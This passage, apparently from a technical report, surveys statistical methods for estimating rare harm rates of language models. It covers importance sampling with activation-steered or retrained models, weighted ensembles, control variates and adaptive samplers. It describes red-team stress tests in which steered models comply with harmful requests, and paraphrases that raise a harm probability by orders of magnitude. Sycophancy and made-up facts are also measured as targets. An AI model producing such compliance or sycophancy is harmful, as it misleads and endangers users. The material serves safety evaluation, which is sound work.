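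The potential gain is still large. In the running example with three harms, suppose the modified model produces the matching harm in half of its responses to prompts in each special stratum, and each harm in 1% of its responses to ordinary prompts. If D is zero in every stratum, the relative standard error of each rate falls from 24.8% to 5.6% with the same 3,000 responses.

### Why long responses make the weights unstable

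A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. The response weight is therefore also a product, with one ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound, even those unrelated to harm.

Suppose that at every token the deployed model picks between two equally harmless wordings with probability 50% each, while the modified model picks them with probabilities of 57% and 43%. The ratio still averages 1, but its square averages 1.02. This multiplies the average squared weight by about 7 over 100 tokens and by about 20,000 over 500 tokens. In the example where 100 responses were enough, the team would now need about 1,350 responses of 100 tokens, or about 4 million responses of 500 tokens, which is four times as many as it would need sampling from the deployed model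 without weights.

Angell and colleagues use two remedies. One is to have the modified model write only the first tokens and the deployed model write the rest, which all have a ratio of 1. With a switch after 50 tokens, the example would need about 440 responses, whatever their length, provided that half of them still ended in harm. This works when the opening largely determines whether the model will comply, but less well if the deployed model tends to start refusing after the switch.

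The other remedy is to mix the two models' probabilities at every token. An equal mixture turns 57% and 43% into 53.5% and 46.5%, and the average squared weight after 500 tokens falls from about 20,000 to about 12. Mixing also makes harm less frequent, so the team has to balance the two effects.

The team can cap the response weights by mixing whole responses, as in the defensive mixtures for prompts. The deployed model writes, say, 10% of the responses from start to finish, and the team divides p(y|s) by the overall probability of the response under this mixture, so no weight can exceed 10. This requires both models' probabilities for each response, which the team has to compute anyway. Token-by-token mixing does not give a useful cap. With an equal mixture each token's ratio is at most 2, but the product of 500 ratios can still be as large as 2^500.

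### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

The modified model must be able to give every harmful response that the deployed model can give. A model that samples from its full vocabulary meets this condition because it gives every token some probability. But many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling. If the team applies such a cut-off to the modified model, it may rule out the opening words of a harmful response that the deployed model can still give, and the estimate will miss that response however large the sample. Mixing in the deployed model from the first token fixes this, but switching to the deployed model partway through a response does not.

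The probabilities in the numerator must be those of the deployed system, with its system prompt, cut-offs and temperature. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. If a model chooses between two openings and picks the compliant one 10% of the time at temperature 1, it picks that opening only about 4% of the time at temperature 0.7. A team that computes its weights at the wrong temperature gets an unbiased estimate of the rate at that temperature, not of the deployed system's rate.

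Numerical errors compound in the same way as real differences. The software that computes the probabilities may differ slightly from the software that generates the responses. If this makes every token's ratio 0.1% too high, the weight of a 1,000-token response will be 2.7 times too large.

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the weight must include the reasoning tokens, even if the judge reads only the answer, as Angell and colleagues point out. In a conversation, the weight is the product of the ratios for all the model's turns. The user's turns cancel if the same simulated user writes them for both models, but the harm rate then refers to conversations with that simulated user. Angell and colleagues did not test either extension, and both make the sequences much longer.

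### The test on 313 harmful requests

Angell and colleagues tested their method on five small, safety-trained open models. They made the modified versions by changing the models' internal activations during generation, with adjustable strength. As a reference, they gave each deployed model 313 harmful requests and drew 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1. A response counted as harmful if a judge model labeled it harmful.

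The rise from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, mentioned earlier, comes from these reference samples. The share of requests with at least one harmful response also rose from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

For each model, they then chose the strength of the modification, the mixing proportion and the handover point. They tried random combinations on a tenth of the requests and used a weighted estimate to pick the one closest to the ideal proposal. A stronger modification gave more harmful responses but also more uneven weights, so the strongest setting was not the best. With the chosen settings, they drew 1,000 new responses per request. The estimates generally agreed with the reference while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 responses could be enough for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

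The test provides little evidence about rarer harms. A request with a 1 in 10,000 probability of harm has a 37% chance of producing none in the reference sample, and the comparison left out every request that produced none. Some published estimates are far too low to check against the reference sample, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. That estimate may be right, but a modified model that rarely produces the deployed model's usual kind of harm would also give a tiny estimate in most runs.

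Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. Another model wrote 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no tricks to get past the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the harm rate over many prompts. If the team draws k responses to each prompt and n responses in total, the variance of the estimated harm rate is (kB + W)/n, where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance of a single weighted result within a prompt. Sampling from a modified model reduces W but does not change B. If new prompts use none of the budget, it is best to draw one response per prompt.

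### Using one modified model for several harms

A modified model that improves the estimate of one harm rate may not improve the others. In the running example, suppose the modified model gives dangerous cyber help more often than the deployed model but encourages self-harm no more often. The error in the estimated self-harm rate then stays at 24.8% at best, and usually rises, because the importance weights now vary without the sample containing more self-harm responses.

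Angell and colleagues did not test this directly. They built separate modifications for harmful compliance, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts. The method worked for all three. It helped more with sycophancy than with made-up facts, and sycophancy was the rarer of the two on their 20 test prompts for each trait.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They tuned two samplers to estimate how often a small story-writing model produced a very toxic continuation of one prompt. One was the method of Angell and colleagues. The other, from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), uses a learned function to steer partial responses towards a chosen outcome. For the original definition of toxicity, the average estimates were within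 8% of the reference. Liu and colleagues then reused the samples with lower toxicity thresholds, which added milder cases. At the lowest threshold, both methods' estimates were about 60% too low.

Liu and colleagues explain this by proving that the ideal proposal for one harm gives zero probability to anything outside it, which makes the reused estimate biased. Practical proposals usually keep some probability everywhere, so their estimates can remain unbiased in theory. But most runs then miss the newly added cases, and the estimate is correct on average only because a few runs have huge weights. A team with a limited budget will therefore probably still underestimate the rate.

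As with prompts, the team can solve this by building a proposal for each harm and mixing them. In the running example, it could use the cyber version of the model for hacking prompts, the self-harm version for distress prompts and the data-leak version for prompts about private individuals. For ordinary prompts, it would pick one of the three at random and divide by the response's average probability under all three. If each version is as good for its own harm as the single modified model assumed earlier, every rate has a relative standard error of at most 5.7%, compared with 5.6%. The team should still add the deployed model to each mixture, because a hacking prompt, for instance, might lead to a data leak.

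### Weighted ensembles

Liu and colleagues propose a method that needs no modified model. It starts many responses from the deployed model, pauses them after a few tokens, and makes extra copies of those that look likely to end in harm. Suppose there are 100 responses, each with weight 0.01, and two have begun to comply. The method draws 50 copies from the two compliant openings and 50 from the other 98. Each compliant copy gets a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each of the others 0.98/50 = 0.0196, so each group keeps its total weight. The deployed model then continues all 100 copies, and the method can pause and copy again. If 10 compliant copies and none of the others end in harm, the estimate is 10 × 0.0004 = 0.004.

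This estimate is unbiased at any sample size, however the team forms the groups, because the deployed model generates every token and copying doesn't change the expected total weight of harmful responses. The same is true for every harm, so one run gives unbiased estimates of several rates. In the toxicity test, the weighted ensembles stayed within about 14% of the reference at all the lower thresholds, but those thresholds only widened the definition of a single harm. Groups that separate cyber help from refusals may not make a data-leak estimate any more precise.

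The measured gains over direct sampling are modest. In one test, the true rate was about 1.2 in 100,000 and each run used 14,336 samples. The best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, but the standard deviation of its estimates was still 1.6 times the true rate. Applying the same efficiency formula to the reported spreads of the two rival methods gives about 0.6 and 0.5 times the efficiency of direct sampling.

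Liu and colleagues emphasise that their average over 40 runs came within 1% to 4% of the reference for the best versions, compared with 35% for Angell and colleagues' method. But the runs varied so much that chance alone would typically move these averages by 25% to 50%, so the differences mean little. On harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues' method was no more precise than direct sampling when the harm probability was 3% or 4%. At 0.25%, its variance was about a fifth of direct sampling's, though this result comes from only five runs.

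The method also needs some compliant openings to copy. If only one response in a million starts in a way that can lead to harm, and nothing earlier distinguishes it, a sample of 1,000 responses will almost never include such a response.

### Retrained copies and black-box methods

Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimate the probability of much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. The training rewards progress towards the event and penalises departures from the original model. It needs only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely, whereas earlier methods need examples of the event to build or tune the sampler, and collecting those can be as hard as the original problem. After training, the team freezes the copy and draws a fresh sample, so the estimate is unbiased if the copy can produce the event in every way the original model can.

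They tested it mainly on whether a given token appears in the output, because they could compute the true probability accurately even when it was as low as 1 in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the cost of training. The estimates were still imprecise. With 128 responses per estimate from GPT-2 Small, an early, small language model, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. The outputs were at most 50 tokens long, so these results do not show that the method works for answers of ordinary length.

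Outside testers often cannot see a model's probabilities. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and responses. It generates artificial prompts from random numbers and raises a severity threshold in steps. If a tenth of the prompts pass at each of three thresholds, and a fifth of those that pass all three reach the final level, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002. The method uses the same samples to set the thresholds and to calculate the estimate, so the estimate generally has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

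Eshra and colleagues applied the method to excessively long outputs from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among other models, with as few as 200 evaluations. But the target models always gave their most likely response, so the result is a probability over prompts and does not account for randomness in the responses. The prompts also do not represent real use, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in deployment. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, which a yes-or-no judge does not provide.

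### Extrapolation

Some methods assume a pattern for the rare event instead of sampling it. Wu and Hilton introduced an early example in 2024, when they estimated how often random inputs would make a given token the model's most likely output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) recount in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling over inputs was unbiased in principle but often found no input that had this effect, and so returned zero. An alternative method split the model's internal activations into two parts and recombined them as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events.

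Parulekar and Liu replace the independence assumption with a fitted distribution of activations and explore it in stages. Their estimate is unbiased only to the extent that the fitted distribution is right. Their method often did better than the older one when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A cautious developer could therefore reasonably choose a biased estimate if the direction of the bias is known.

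Another kind of extrapolation uses a series of models between an unsafe version and the deployed one. The team measures the harm probability in the models where harm is common and extends the trend to the deployed model. Suppose it finds 50%, 5% and 0.5% in three equally spaced models, and the deployed model is two steps further along. The extrapolated probability is then 0.005%. But if a second kind of harm occurs in 0.02% of responses from every model, it would hardly show in the three measurements, and the true probability would be 0.025%, five times as high. Drawing more responses from the same three models would make the estimate more stable but not much more accurate.

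| Method | Is it unbiased? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Modified activations (Angell and colleagues) | Yes, with fixed settings and full coverage | Activations and token probabilities |
| Learned steering (*Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*) | Yes, once the steering function is fixed and if it excludes no harmful response | Token probabilities and training of the steering function |
| Retrained copy (Yang, Mittal and colleagues) | Yes, with a fresh sample and full coverage | Model weights and gradients |
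| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Yes, at any sample size | Ability to continue partial responses; activations help |
| Rising thresholds (Eshra and colleagues) | Nearly, for artificial prompts only | Prompts and responses |
| Fitted activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Only if the fitted distribution is right | Activations |
| Trend between models | Only if the trend continues | A less safe version and token probabilities |

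Extrapolated probabilities can still help plan an unbiased study. The prompt designs need a rough estimate of each stratum's risk, which a small pilot cannot supply when harm is very rare. If the team uses the extrapolated probabilities only to set each stratum's share of the prompts, and keeps some prompts in every stratum, errors in them make the final estimate less precise but do not bias it.

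## Using quantities with known averages to reduce the error

After drawing its prompts and judging the responses, the team can use control variates to make the estimates more precise with almost no extra work. In the first example, the hacking label removed only about 5% of the variance, a small gain that is typical for rare harms. Control variates help much more when harm is common among the draws, for instance when a modified model writes the responses.

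### The best coefficient and the possible gain

For draws from the target distribution, let z be the control variate minus its known average. Since z averages zero, h − βz averages the harm rate μ for any fixed β. Its variance is

Var(h) − 2β Cov(h, z) + β² Var(z)

The covariance Cov(h, z) measures how closely harm and the control variate rise and fall together. The expression is a parabola in β, with its lowest point at

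β* = Cov(h, z) / Var(z)

This is the slope of the least-squares line that predicts h from z. Using it reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²) Var(h), where ρ is the correlation between h and z, so the gain is large only when the correlation is high. According to *Variance Reduction Techniques*, a correlation of 0.95 reduces the number of draws needed by a factor of ten, 0.90 by a factor of five, and 0.70 by a factor of two. With several control variates, ρ² becomes the share of Var(h) that their best linear combination explains.

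The coefficient β doesn't have to be accurate. If it differs from β* by a fraction δ, the variance factor is 1 − ρ²(1 − δ²), so a coefficient that is 50% too large or too small still gives three quarters of the maximum variance reduction. The variance increases only if β has the wrong sign or is more than twice β*.

Rare harms limit how high the correlation can be. *A Hilbert Space Approach To Variance Reduction* (Szechtman, 2005) shows that control variates built from a variable X can at best remove the variance between values of X, not the variance within them. Here X is the prompt. If θ(s) is the probability that prompt s leads to harm, the total variance is μ(1 − μ), and the part between prompts is the variance of θ(s). When no prompt has a harm probability above θ_max, this part is at most a fraction θ_max of the total. So if the riskiest prompts lead to harm 5% of the time, no control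 variate computed from the prompts can remove more than 5% of the variance of direct sampling, however good the classifier.

A control variate can remove more variance if the risk is concentrated in a few prompts. Suppose that a tenth of the hacking prompts cause all the cyber help in their stratum, each with a probability of 50%, and that a classifier can identify them. Using the classifier's label as a control variate would remove 49% of the variance and lower the relative standard error of direct sampling from 81% to 58%. Using the classifier to choose prompts would help far more: with the flagged prompts as their own stratum, the best design for cyber help alone would have an error of 13%.

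Control variates can also reduce the error more when a modified model makes harm common. In the earlier design with a modified model, using the stratum labels as control variates lowers the error of each rate from 5.6% to 4.2%, which is equivalent to saving 44% of the responses. When the deployed model writes the responses and the strata have equal shares, the same labels only lower the error from 27.1% to 27.0%.

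### Quantities with known averages

A red team has several possible control variates:

| Control variate | Where the known average comes from | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stratum label | Target share of the stratum | Explains nothing within a stratum |
| Prompt feature, such as length or language | Calculation over the whole prompt pool | Often only weakly related to harm |
| Score from a cheap prompt classifier | Running the classifier on the whole pool | Pool and test must use the same classifier version |
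| Probability of a prompt under one mixture component, divided by its probability under the mixture | Always 1 for draws from the mixture | Gains little when harm is rare |
| Probability of a response under the deployed model, divided by its probability under the modified model | Always 1 for draws from the modified model | Very noisy for long responses |

The classifier score is attractive because it needs no responses from the model under test. A team can score a million logged prompts and then test 3,000 of them. If the pool itself is the target distribution, the average is exact. If the pool is a random sample of M prompts from a wider target distribution, independent of the n test draws, the variance with the best coefficient is

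Var(h) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M]

With M at one million and n at 3,000, the second term is negligible.

Features of the responses are harder to use. Refusal, for example, may correlate strongly with harm, but the refusal rate depends on the model under test, so the team doesn't know it beforehand. The probability ratio in the last row of the table avoids this problem. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) applies control variates to a measure of how much two models' output distributions differ. Its method can use any function of the output whose average can be computed efficiently.

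The component ratios in the fourth row are the control variates used in the Owen–Zhou bound. One of them is always redundant, because their sum, weighted by the mixture shares, equals 1 for every draw. He and Owen suggest dropping one ratio or using a regression method that works despite the redundancy.

Evaluators also use cheap judgements of the outputs as control variates for expensive ones. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) does this for head-to-head win rates, and *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) does so when only a small random fraction of items have trusted labels. A later section applies the idea to human audits and judge models.

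### When the "known" average is wrong

If the supposed average is too high by ε, the estimate is too high by βε on average. With the best coefficient for a correct average, the control variate reduces the mean squared error only if

|ε| < (standard deviation of the control variate) / √n

The right side is the typical error of the sample average, so the supposed average must be closer to the truth than an average the team could have computed from its own n draws. In the earlier example with an outdated share of hacking prompts, the supposed average was off by 0.2 percentage points. For 3,000 draws the limit is also about 0.2 points, so the mistake cancels the whole gain. For 30,000 draws the limit falls to 0.06 points, and the control variate makes the estimate worse.

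Szechtman gives β*/(1 + nε²/Var(z)) as the coefficient that minimises the mean squared error when the average is off by ε. This is half of β* when the error is as large as the limit above, and it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Using it requires a rough estimate of ε, which a team might get by comparing the traffic shares of recent months.

### Combining control variates with importance weights

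When the draws come from a proposal, the team weights the control variate along with the harm:

estimate = average of w × (h − βz)

where w is the importance weight. He and Owen show that this is unbiased for any fixed β, but the proposal now has to cover more. It must include every trial that can end in harm and also every trial where z isn't zero, even if harm is impossible there.

Suppose that ordinary prompts never cause harm and the team skips them. Plain importance sampling would correctly average 0.0005 for cyber help. If the team adds z, the hacking label minus 0.01, as a control variate with β = 0.05, the estimate averages 0.000015, which is 97% too low. The weighted values of z no longer average zero because the sample includes the hacking prompts, where z is 0.99, but not the ordinary prompts, where z is −0.01. He and Owen instead average w × (h − βc), where c is the label itself,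 and then add β times the known average of c. Both h and c are zero for ordinary prompts, so skipping them does not bias this estimate.

### One set of weights for every harm

A team with three harms and several control variates could fit a separate set of coefficients for each harm. Leluc, Zhuman and colleagues (2022), in *A Quadrature Rule combining Control Variates and Adaptive Importance Sampling*, found a way to do the fitting once. They designed the method for proposals that change during the run, but it works equally well with a fixed proposal. The derivation has four steps:

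1. Divide the weighted sum of harms by the sum of the weights, instead of by the number of draws. This is called normalising the weights.
2. Notice that the result is the number a that minimises Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − a)², the weighted squared distance to the observed harms.
3. Add the control variates and minimise Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − a − b·zᵢ)² over both a and the coefficients b. This is a weighted least-squares regression, and its intercept a is the new estimate.
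4. Rewrite the intercept as a weighted average of the harms. To do so, use the control variates to predict the constant 1, with the same weights and no intercept, and call the prediction errors eᵢ. The final weight of draw i is wᵢeᵢ / Σ wⱼeⱼ.

The calculation of the final weights doesn't use harm, so the team can compute them once and use them for cyber help, self-harm and data leaks, or for a new harm that someone defines months later, provided that a judge can still assess the stored responses. Normalising also means that the team only needs relative target probabilities, such as one prompt being ten times as common as another.

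A sample of four draws shows the effect. Suppose the equal-strata proposal happens to give two ordinary prompts, with importance weights of 3.88, and two special ones, with weights of 0.04. The control variate is 1 for an ordinary prompt and 0 for a special one, minus the known share of 0.97, so z is 0.03 or −0.97. The coefficient that best predicts the constant 1 is

(2 × 3.88 × 0.03 − 2 × 0.04 × 0.97) / (2 × 3.88 × 0.03² + 2 × 0.04 × 0.97²) = 1.887

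The prediction errors are 1 − 1.887 × 0.03 = 0.943 for the ordinary draws and 1 + 1.887 × 0.97 = 2.830 for the special ones. Multiplying by the importance weights and dividing by the total gives the last row of this table:

| Method | Each ordinary draw | Each special draw | Total for ordinary draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weight divided by 4 | 0.970 | 0.010 | 1.940 |
| Normalised weights | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.990 |
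| Normalised weights with the control variate | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.970 |

The proposal should produce one ordinary prompt in four draws on average, but this sample has two, so the unnormalised weights add up to 1.96 instead of 1. Normalising corrects the total but still gives the ordinary draws 99% of it. Only the control variate restores their true share of 97%. If one special draw produces cyber help and the other encourages self-harm, its estimate for each harm is 0.015. Both estimates are much too high, as they would be after any hit in a sample of four.

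Using labels for three of the four strata restores all four shares in the same way, since the fourth label is redundant. The estimate is then the sum of each stratum's harm fraction multiplied by its target share. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. Szechtman proves that, for draws from the target distribution, post-stratification and the best control variates based on stratum labels give estimates whose difference becomes negligible next to the random error as the sample grows.

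Restoring the shares is an example of what Leluc and colleagues call exact integration. If a quantity is a constant plus a linear combination of the control variates, the method returns its true average from any sample for which the weights exist. In practice, a harm is never such a combination, because two responses to the same prompt can differ. The method is therefore exact for the shares and feature averages the team already knows, but not for the harm rate.

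Some final weights can be negative when the control variate is a score instead of a label. If the sample contains too many high-scoring prompts, the regression may give the highest-scoring one a negative weight, and a harmful response to that prompt would then lower the estimated harm rate. Szechtman notes that negative weights become very unlikely in large samples. In small samples, evaluators may want to check for them or divide the scores into a few bands, because labels for bands or strata never lead to negative weights.

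### The error bound and its assumptions

Leluc and colleagues also prove a limit on the error at finite sample sizes, under three assumptions:

1. At every stage, the target probability of any item is at most K times its probability under the proposal, so no importance weight exceeds K.
2. The control variates are bounded, and none of them is a linear combination of the others.
3. Large values of the weighted residual are rare. The residual is the part of h that remains after subtracting the true rate and the best linear prediction from the control variates. The probability that it exceeds t in size, once multiplied by the importance weight, must be at most 2·exp(−t²/2τ²) for some number τ.

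With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most

6τ √(log(10/δ)/n) + 144 K B τ log(10m/δ)/n

as long as n is at least 72 K² B log(10m/δ). Here m is the number of control variates, and B measures how extreme they can get relative to their usual spread. The first term dominates in large samples. It shows how the two methods combine: τ is small if the weights are moderate and the control variates predict the outcome well.

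For rare harms, the bound is too loose to be useful. In the running example with equal strata and the single "ordinary" label, K is 3.88 and B is 32.3. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 186,000 draws, 62 times the budget. Even with that many draws, it only guarantees an error below about 0.41, while the true rate is 0.0005. Much of the looseness comes from the third assumption. An ordinary prompt leads to cyber help in only 2.5 of every million draws, but because its weight is 3.88, τ must be at least 0.74, whereas the standard deviation per draw is 0.0076. The theorem still shows that the estimate converges and how fast, but a red team needs another way to calculate its margin of error.

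### Experiments with smooth functions

Leluc and colleagues tested the method by averaging three smooth functions over cubes with four or eight dimensions. The control variates were polynomials, 240 of them in four dimensions and 1,056 in eight. They summarise the reduction in mean squared error as 10- to 100-fold, so the typical error was about 3 to 10 times smaller. In their detailed results, however, the factor for one function in eight dimensions was only 2.7 with 5,000 draws, compared with 40 with 50,000. With only 5,000 draws, the 1,056 fitted coefficients were evidently very noisy.

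Adding control variates can therefore make the estimate worse, although in theory it never does in very large samples. In another test, with a target distribution made of two overlapping bell curves in eight dimensions, 44 control variates reduced the mean squared error from 0.045 to 0.00046 with 5,000 draws. With 164, the error was 0.0014, three times as large as with 44. Leluc and colleagues recommend regularisation, which means penalising or removing coefficients that contribute little.

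Leluc and colleagues ran a third test on four standard datasets on house prices, abalone and wine. Simple control variates reduced the mean squared error by a factor of roughly 2 to 10. When they added squares and products, a combination of the control variates matched the quantity being estimated exactly, and the error fell almost to zero, as the theory predicts.

A yes-or-no harm is much harder to predict than these functions. He and Owen's two examples show the difference, though they used component ratios as control variates. With equal mixture weights, the control variates made the estimate 2.2 times as efficient for a function with a sharp peak but only 1.07 times as efficient for a rare event. A red team should expect a gain closer to the one for the rare event, unless a modified model makes harm common.

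### Small biases and how to remove them

Leluc and colleagues' estimate is consistent but generally has some bias. One reason is that normalising the weights means dividing by their sum, which varies from sample to sample, and this inflates the estimate in some samples more than it deflates it in others. With equal strata and plain normalised weights, the estimated rate of cyber help is on average about 0.1% too high with 3,000 draws and 3.7% too high with 100.

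Normalising also requires the proposal to cover the whole target distribution, not only the trials that can end in harm. If the team skips ordinary prompts because it knows they are harmless, the normalised estimate converges to the rate among special prompts, 0.0167 instead of 0.0005. A proposal that draws only harmful trials, which would be ideal without normalisation, always gives a normalised estimate of 100%.

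The other source of bias is fitting the coefficients to the same draws they correct, because a chance excess of harmful responses then affects both the coefficient and the correction. Suppose the team samples directly from the target distribution and a classifier scores hacking prompts as 1, the other special prompts as 0.5 and ordinary prompts as 0. Only the hacking prompts have much risk of cyber help, so the risk doesn't rise linearly with the score. With 3,000 draws, the fitted coefficient makes the estimate about 0.4% too low on average.

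These biases are small compared with random errors of 27% or 80%, and they shrink in proportion to 1/n, while the random error shrinks only as 1/√n. They matter more when averaging many small studies. The average of a thousand normalised estimates, each from 100 draws, has a random error of about 5% and still has an upward bias of 3.7%.

A team that wants an exactly unbiased estimate can go back to the average of w × (h − βz), without normalising. It can either fix β before seeing the data, perhaps using results from an earlier model, or fit β on other draws, such as a pilot sample. In both cases β is independent of the draws it corrects, and the weighted control variate averages zero.

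With cross-fitting, the team doesn't need to set aside a pilot sample. It splits the sample in two, fits a coefficient on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. If the draws are independent and the proposal is fixed, each result is unbiased, and so is their average. With ten parts instead of two, each coefficient comes from 90% of the data. Because the fitted coefficients are weighted sums of the observed harms, the team can still express the procedure as one set of weights for all harms. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses cross-fitted control variates for language-model losses and divergences, for which its main estimator has a higher variance than direct sampling on some prompts.

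Removing the normalisation also changes the best coefficient. Leluc and colleagues use regression to find the β that best predicts harm under the target distribution. He and Owen explain that, without normalisation, the best β comes from regressing the weighted harm wh on the weighted control variate wz. In the running example with equal strata and the "ordinary" label, the first regression gives a β of about −0.017 for cyber help and the second −0.004. Without normalisation, using −0.017 would raise the variance by 1.1%, whereas using −0.004 would lower it by 0.1%.

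Post-stratification is an exception to the general rule about bias. Although it normalises, each harm fraction is unbiased, and so is their weighted sum, if each stratum contains at least one draw and the draws within a stratum follow the target distribution. Problems arise only when a stratum might be empty. With four draws from the equal-strata proposal, there is a 32% chance that all are ordinary or all are special, in which case the method produces no estimate. The simplest fix is to set the number of prompts per stratum in advance, which gives an exactly unbiased estimate without any regression.

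### What the driverless-car study had that prompts lack

The best-known gains from control variates in safety testing come from the overtaking simulations of Yang and colleagues, discussed in the section on designing one sample. They wanted a 90% confidence interval that extended no more than 30% of the estimated crash rate to either side. Ordinary simulated driving needed 121 million tests to achieve this, and importance sampling needed 6.76 million. Adding control variates for the critical moments reduced the number to 592,000, a further factor of 11.4. This factor depends on the order of the tests and on the car. Averaged over 200 reshuffles of the tests, it was 6.8 for the same car and 10.1 across twelve versions of the driving model.

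The simulator had several advantages over a collection of prompts. Recorded driving data supplied probabilities for the other vehicles' behaviour at every time step, so the researchers could calculate the probability of each scenario under every proposal. A red team usually knows the shares of its strata and can average features over a log, but it can't calculate how likely users are to write a particular prompt. The researchers also had simple models of the car under test that predicted which situations might cause a crash. Once the other vehicles' movements were fixed, the tested car's standard driving model determined its response, so a control variate based on the scenario could in principle explain almost all the variance, whereas a language model can answer the same prompt safely one time and harmfully the next.

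The speed-up is uncertain because it is based on the width of the reported confidence intervals. As published, the algorithm subtracts each control variate's sample average instead of its known average. A regression on control variates centred in this way always has the plain average as its intercept, so the estimate doesn't change. But the regression still reduces the residual variance, which the algorithm uses to calculate the confidence interval. If the experiments used this step as written, the roughly tenfold speed-up came from narrower intervals, and the estimates were no more accurate. Red teams can check their own code for this mistake by running it with and without the control variates. If the two estimates are identical in every run, the code is subtracting the wrong average.

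## Changing the sampler during the test without adding bias

Most of the designs so far fix the proposal before the first draw. But a red team may learn from an early batch that one kind of hacking request often works, and want to send more of them. A sampler is adaptive if its next proposal depends on earlier results in this way. Adaptation alone adds no bias, but teams often introduce bias when they handle the results, through practices such as recomputing weights, stopping at a convenient moment or leaving out rounds.

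### Why adaptation alone is harmless

Before draw t, the team looks at the history, meaning all the prompts, responses and judgements so far, and settles on a proposal q_t. It then draws a trial x_t from q_t and records the weighted result for one harm:

Y_t = p(x_t) h(x_t) / q_t(x_t)

For any given history, q_t is a fixed distribution, so the importance sampling identity applies to this single draw:

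average of Y_t given the history = Σ q_t(x) · [p(x) / q_t(x)] · h(x) = Σ p(x) h(x) = μ

The result is μ whatever the history was, so Y_t also averages μ over all histories. The average of Y_1, …, Y_n is therefore unbiased if the team fixed n in advance. The argument works for any harm h, so a sampler that adapts only to cyber results still gives unbiased, though perhaps imprecise, estimates for self-harm and data leaks. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) gives this proof for an adaptive choice of strata, and *Stochastic adaptation of importance sampler* (Lian, 2007) notes that the proposal can depend almost arbitrarily on earlier samples.

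The results are uncorrelated, though not independent, because early ones influence later proposals. Owen and Zhou (2019) explain why they are uncorrelated in *The square root rule for adaptive importance sampling*. By the time of a later draw, the error of an earlier one is fixed, and the later error averages zero whatever the earlier error was. The variances therefore add as they would for independent draws.

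A small example illustrates the proof. Suppose half of all prompts are type A, which always leads to harm, and half are type B, which never does, so the true rate is 0.5. The first draw has equal chances of A and B. If it gives A, the team raises the chance of A to 0.8 for the second draw; otherwise the chance stays at 0.5. The second result averages 0.8 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.5 after an A and 0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.5 after a B.

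The proof assumes the team knows the probability of each item it draws, which is a problem for many attack methods (see "When attackers choose the prompts"). The proposal must also give every trial that can end in harm a nonzero probability, whatever has happened earlier in the test. This rules out always testing whichever stratum currently looks most dangerous, since the others then have probability zero. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) excludes such deterministic rules for the same reason, but allows rules that choose at random with known, changing probabilities. Earlier tests also must not affect how the model responds. If the model remembers previous conversations, or the developer patches it halfway through, the later results no longer average to the original μ.

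The team can also update control-variate coefficients during the test if it fits each coefficient only to earlier draws. Fitting a coefficient to the draws it corrects brings back the small bias described in "Using quantities with known averages to reduce the error".

An unbiased adaptive estimate can still converge to the wrong value. Thijssen and Kappen (2018), in *Consistent Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling and Controlled Diffusions*, construct a case where the true value is about 0.71 and each proposal is centred one unit further from the target distribution than the last. Every weighted sample has an expected value of about 0.71, yet the estimate converges to zero because that expected value increasingly depends on very large weights that almost never occur. An attack generator that drifts further from real user prompts in every round could have the same problem.

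Thijssen and Kappen prove that the estimate converges if a single limit on the size of the weighted results (on a moment slightly above the first) holds for all the proposals. A safe component with a fixed share meets this condition because it caps the weights. Delyon and Portier (2021) show in *Safe adaptive importance sampling* that the safe share can shrink to zero if it does so slowly. In their setting, the estimate then has the same large-sample variance as if the team had used the best proposal from the start.

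### Recomputing old weights

A poor early proposal can produce a few huge weights, which dominate the average even if all later proposals are good. *Adaptive Multiple Importance Sampling* (Cornuet, Marin and colleagues, 2009) reduces this problem by recomputing every weight after each round. The new weight is the item's target probability divided by its average probability under all the proposals used so far, with each proposal counted in proportion to the size of its round. An item that was unlikely under the first proposal but is likely under later ones then loses its huge weight.

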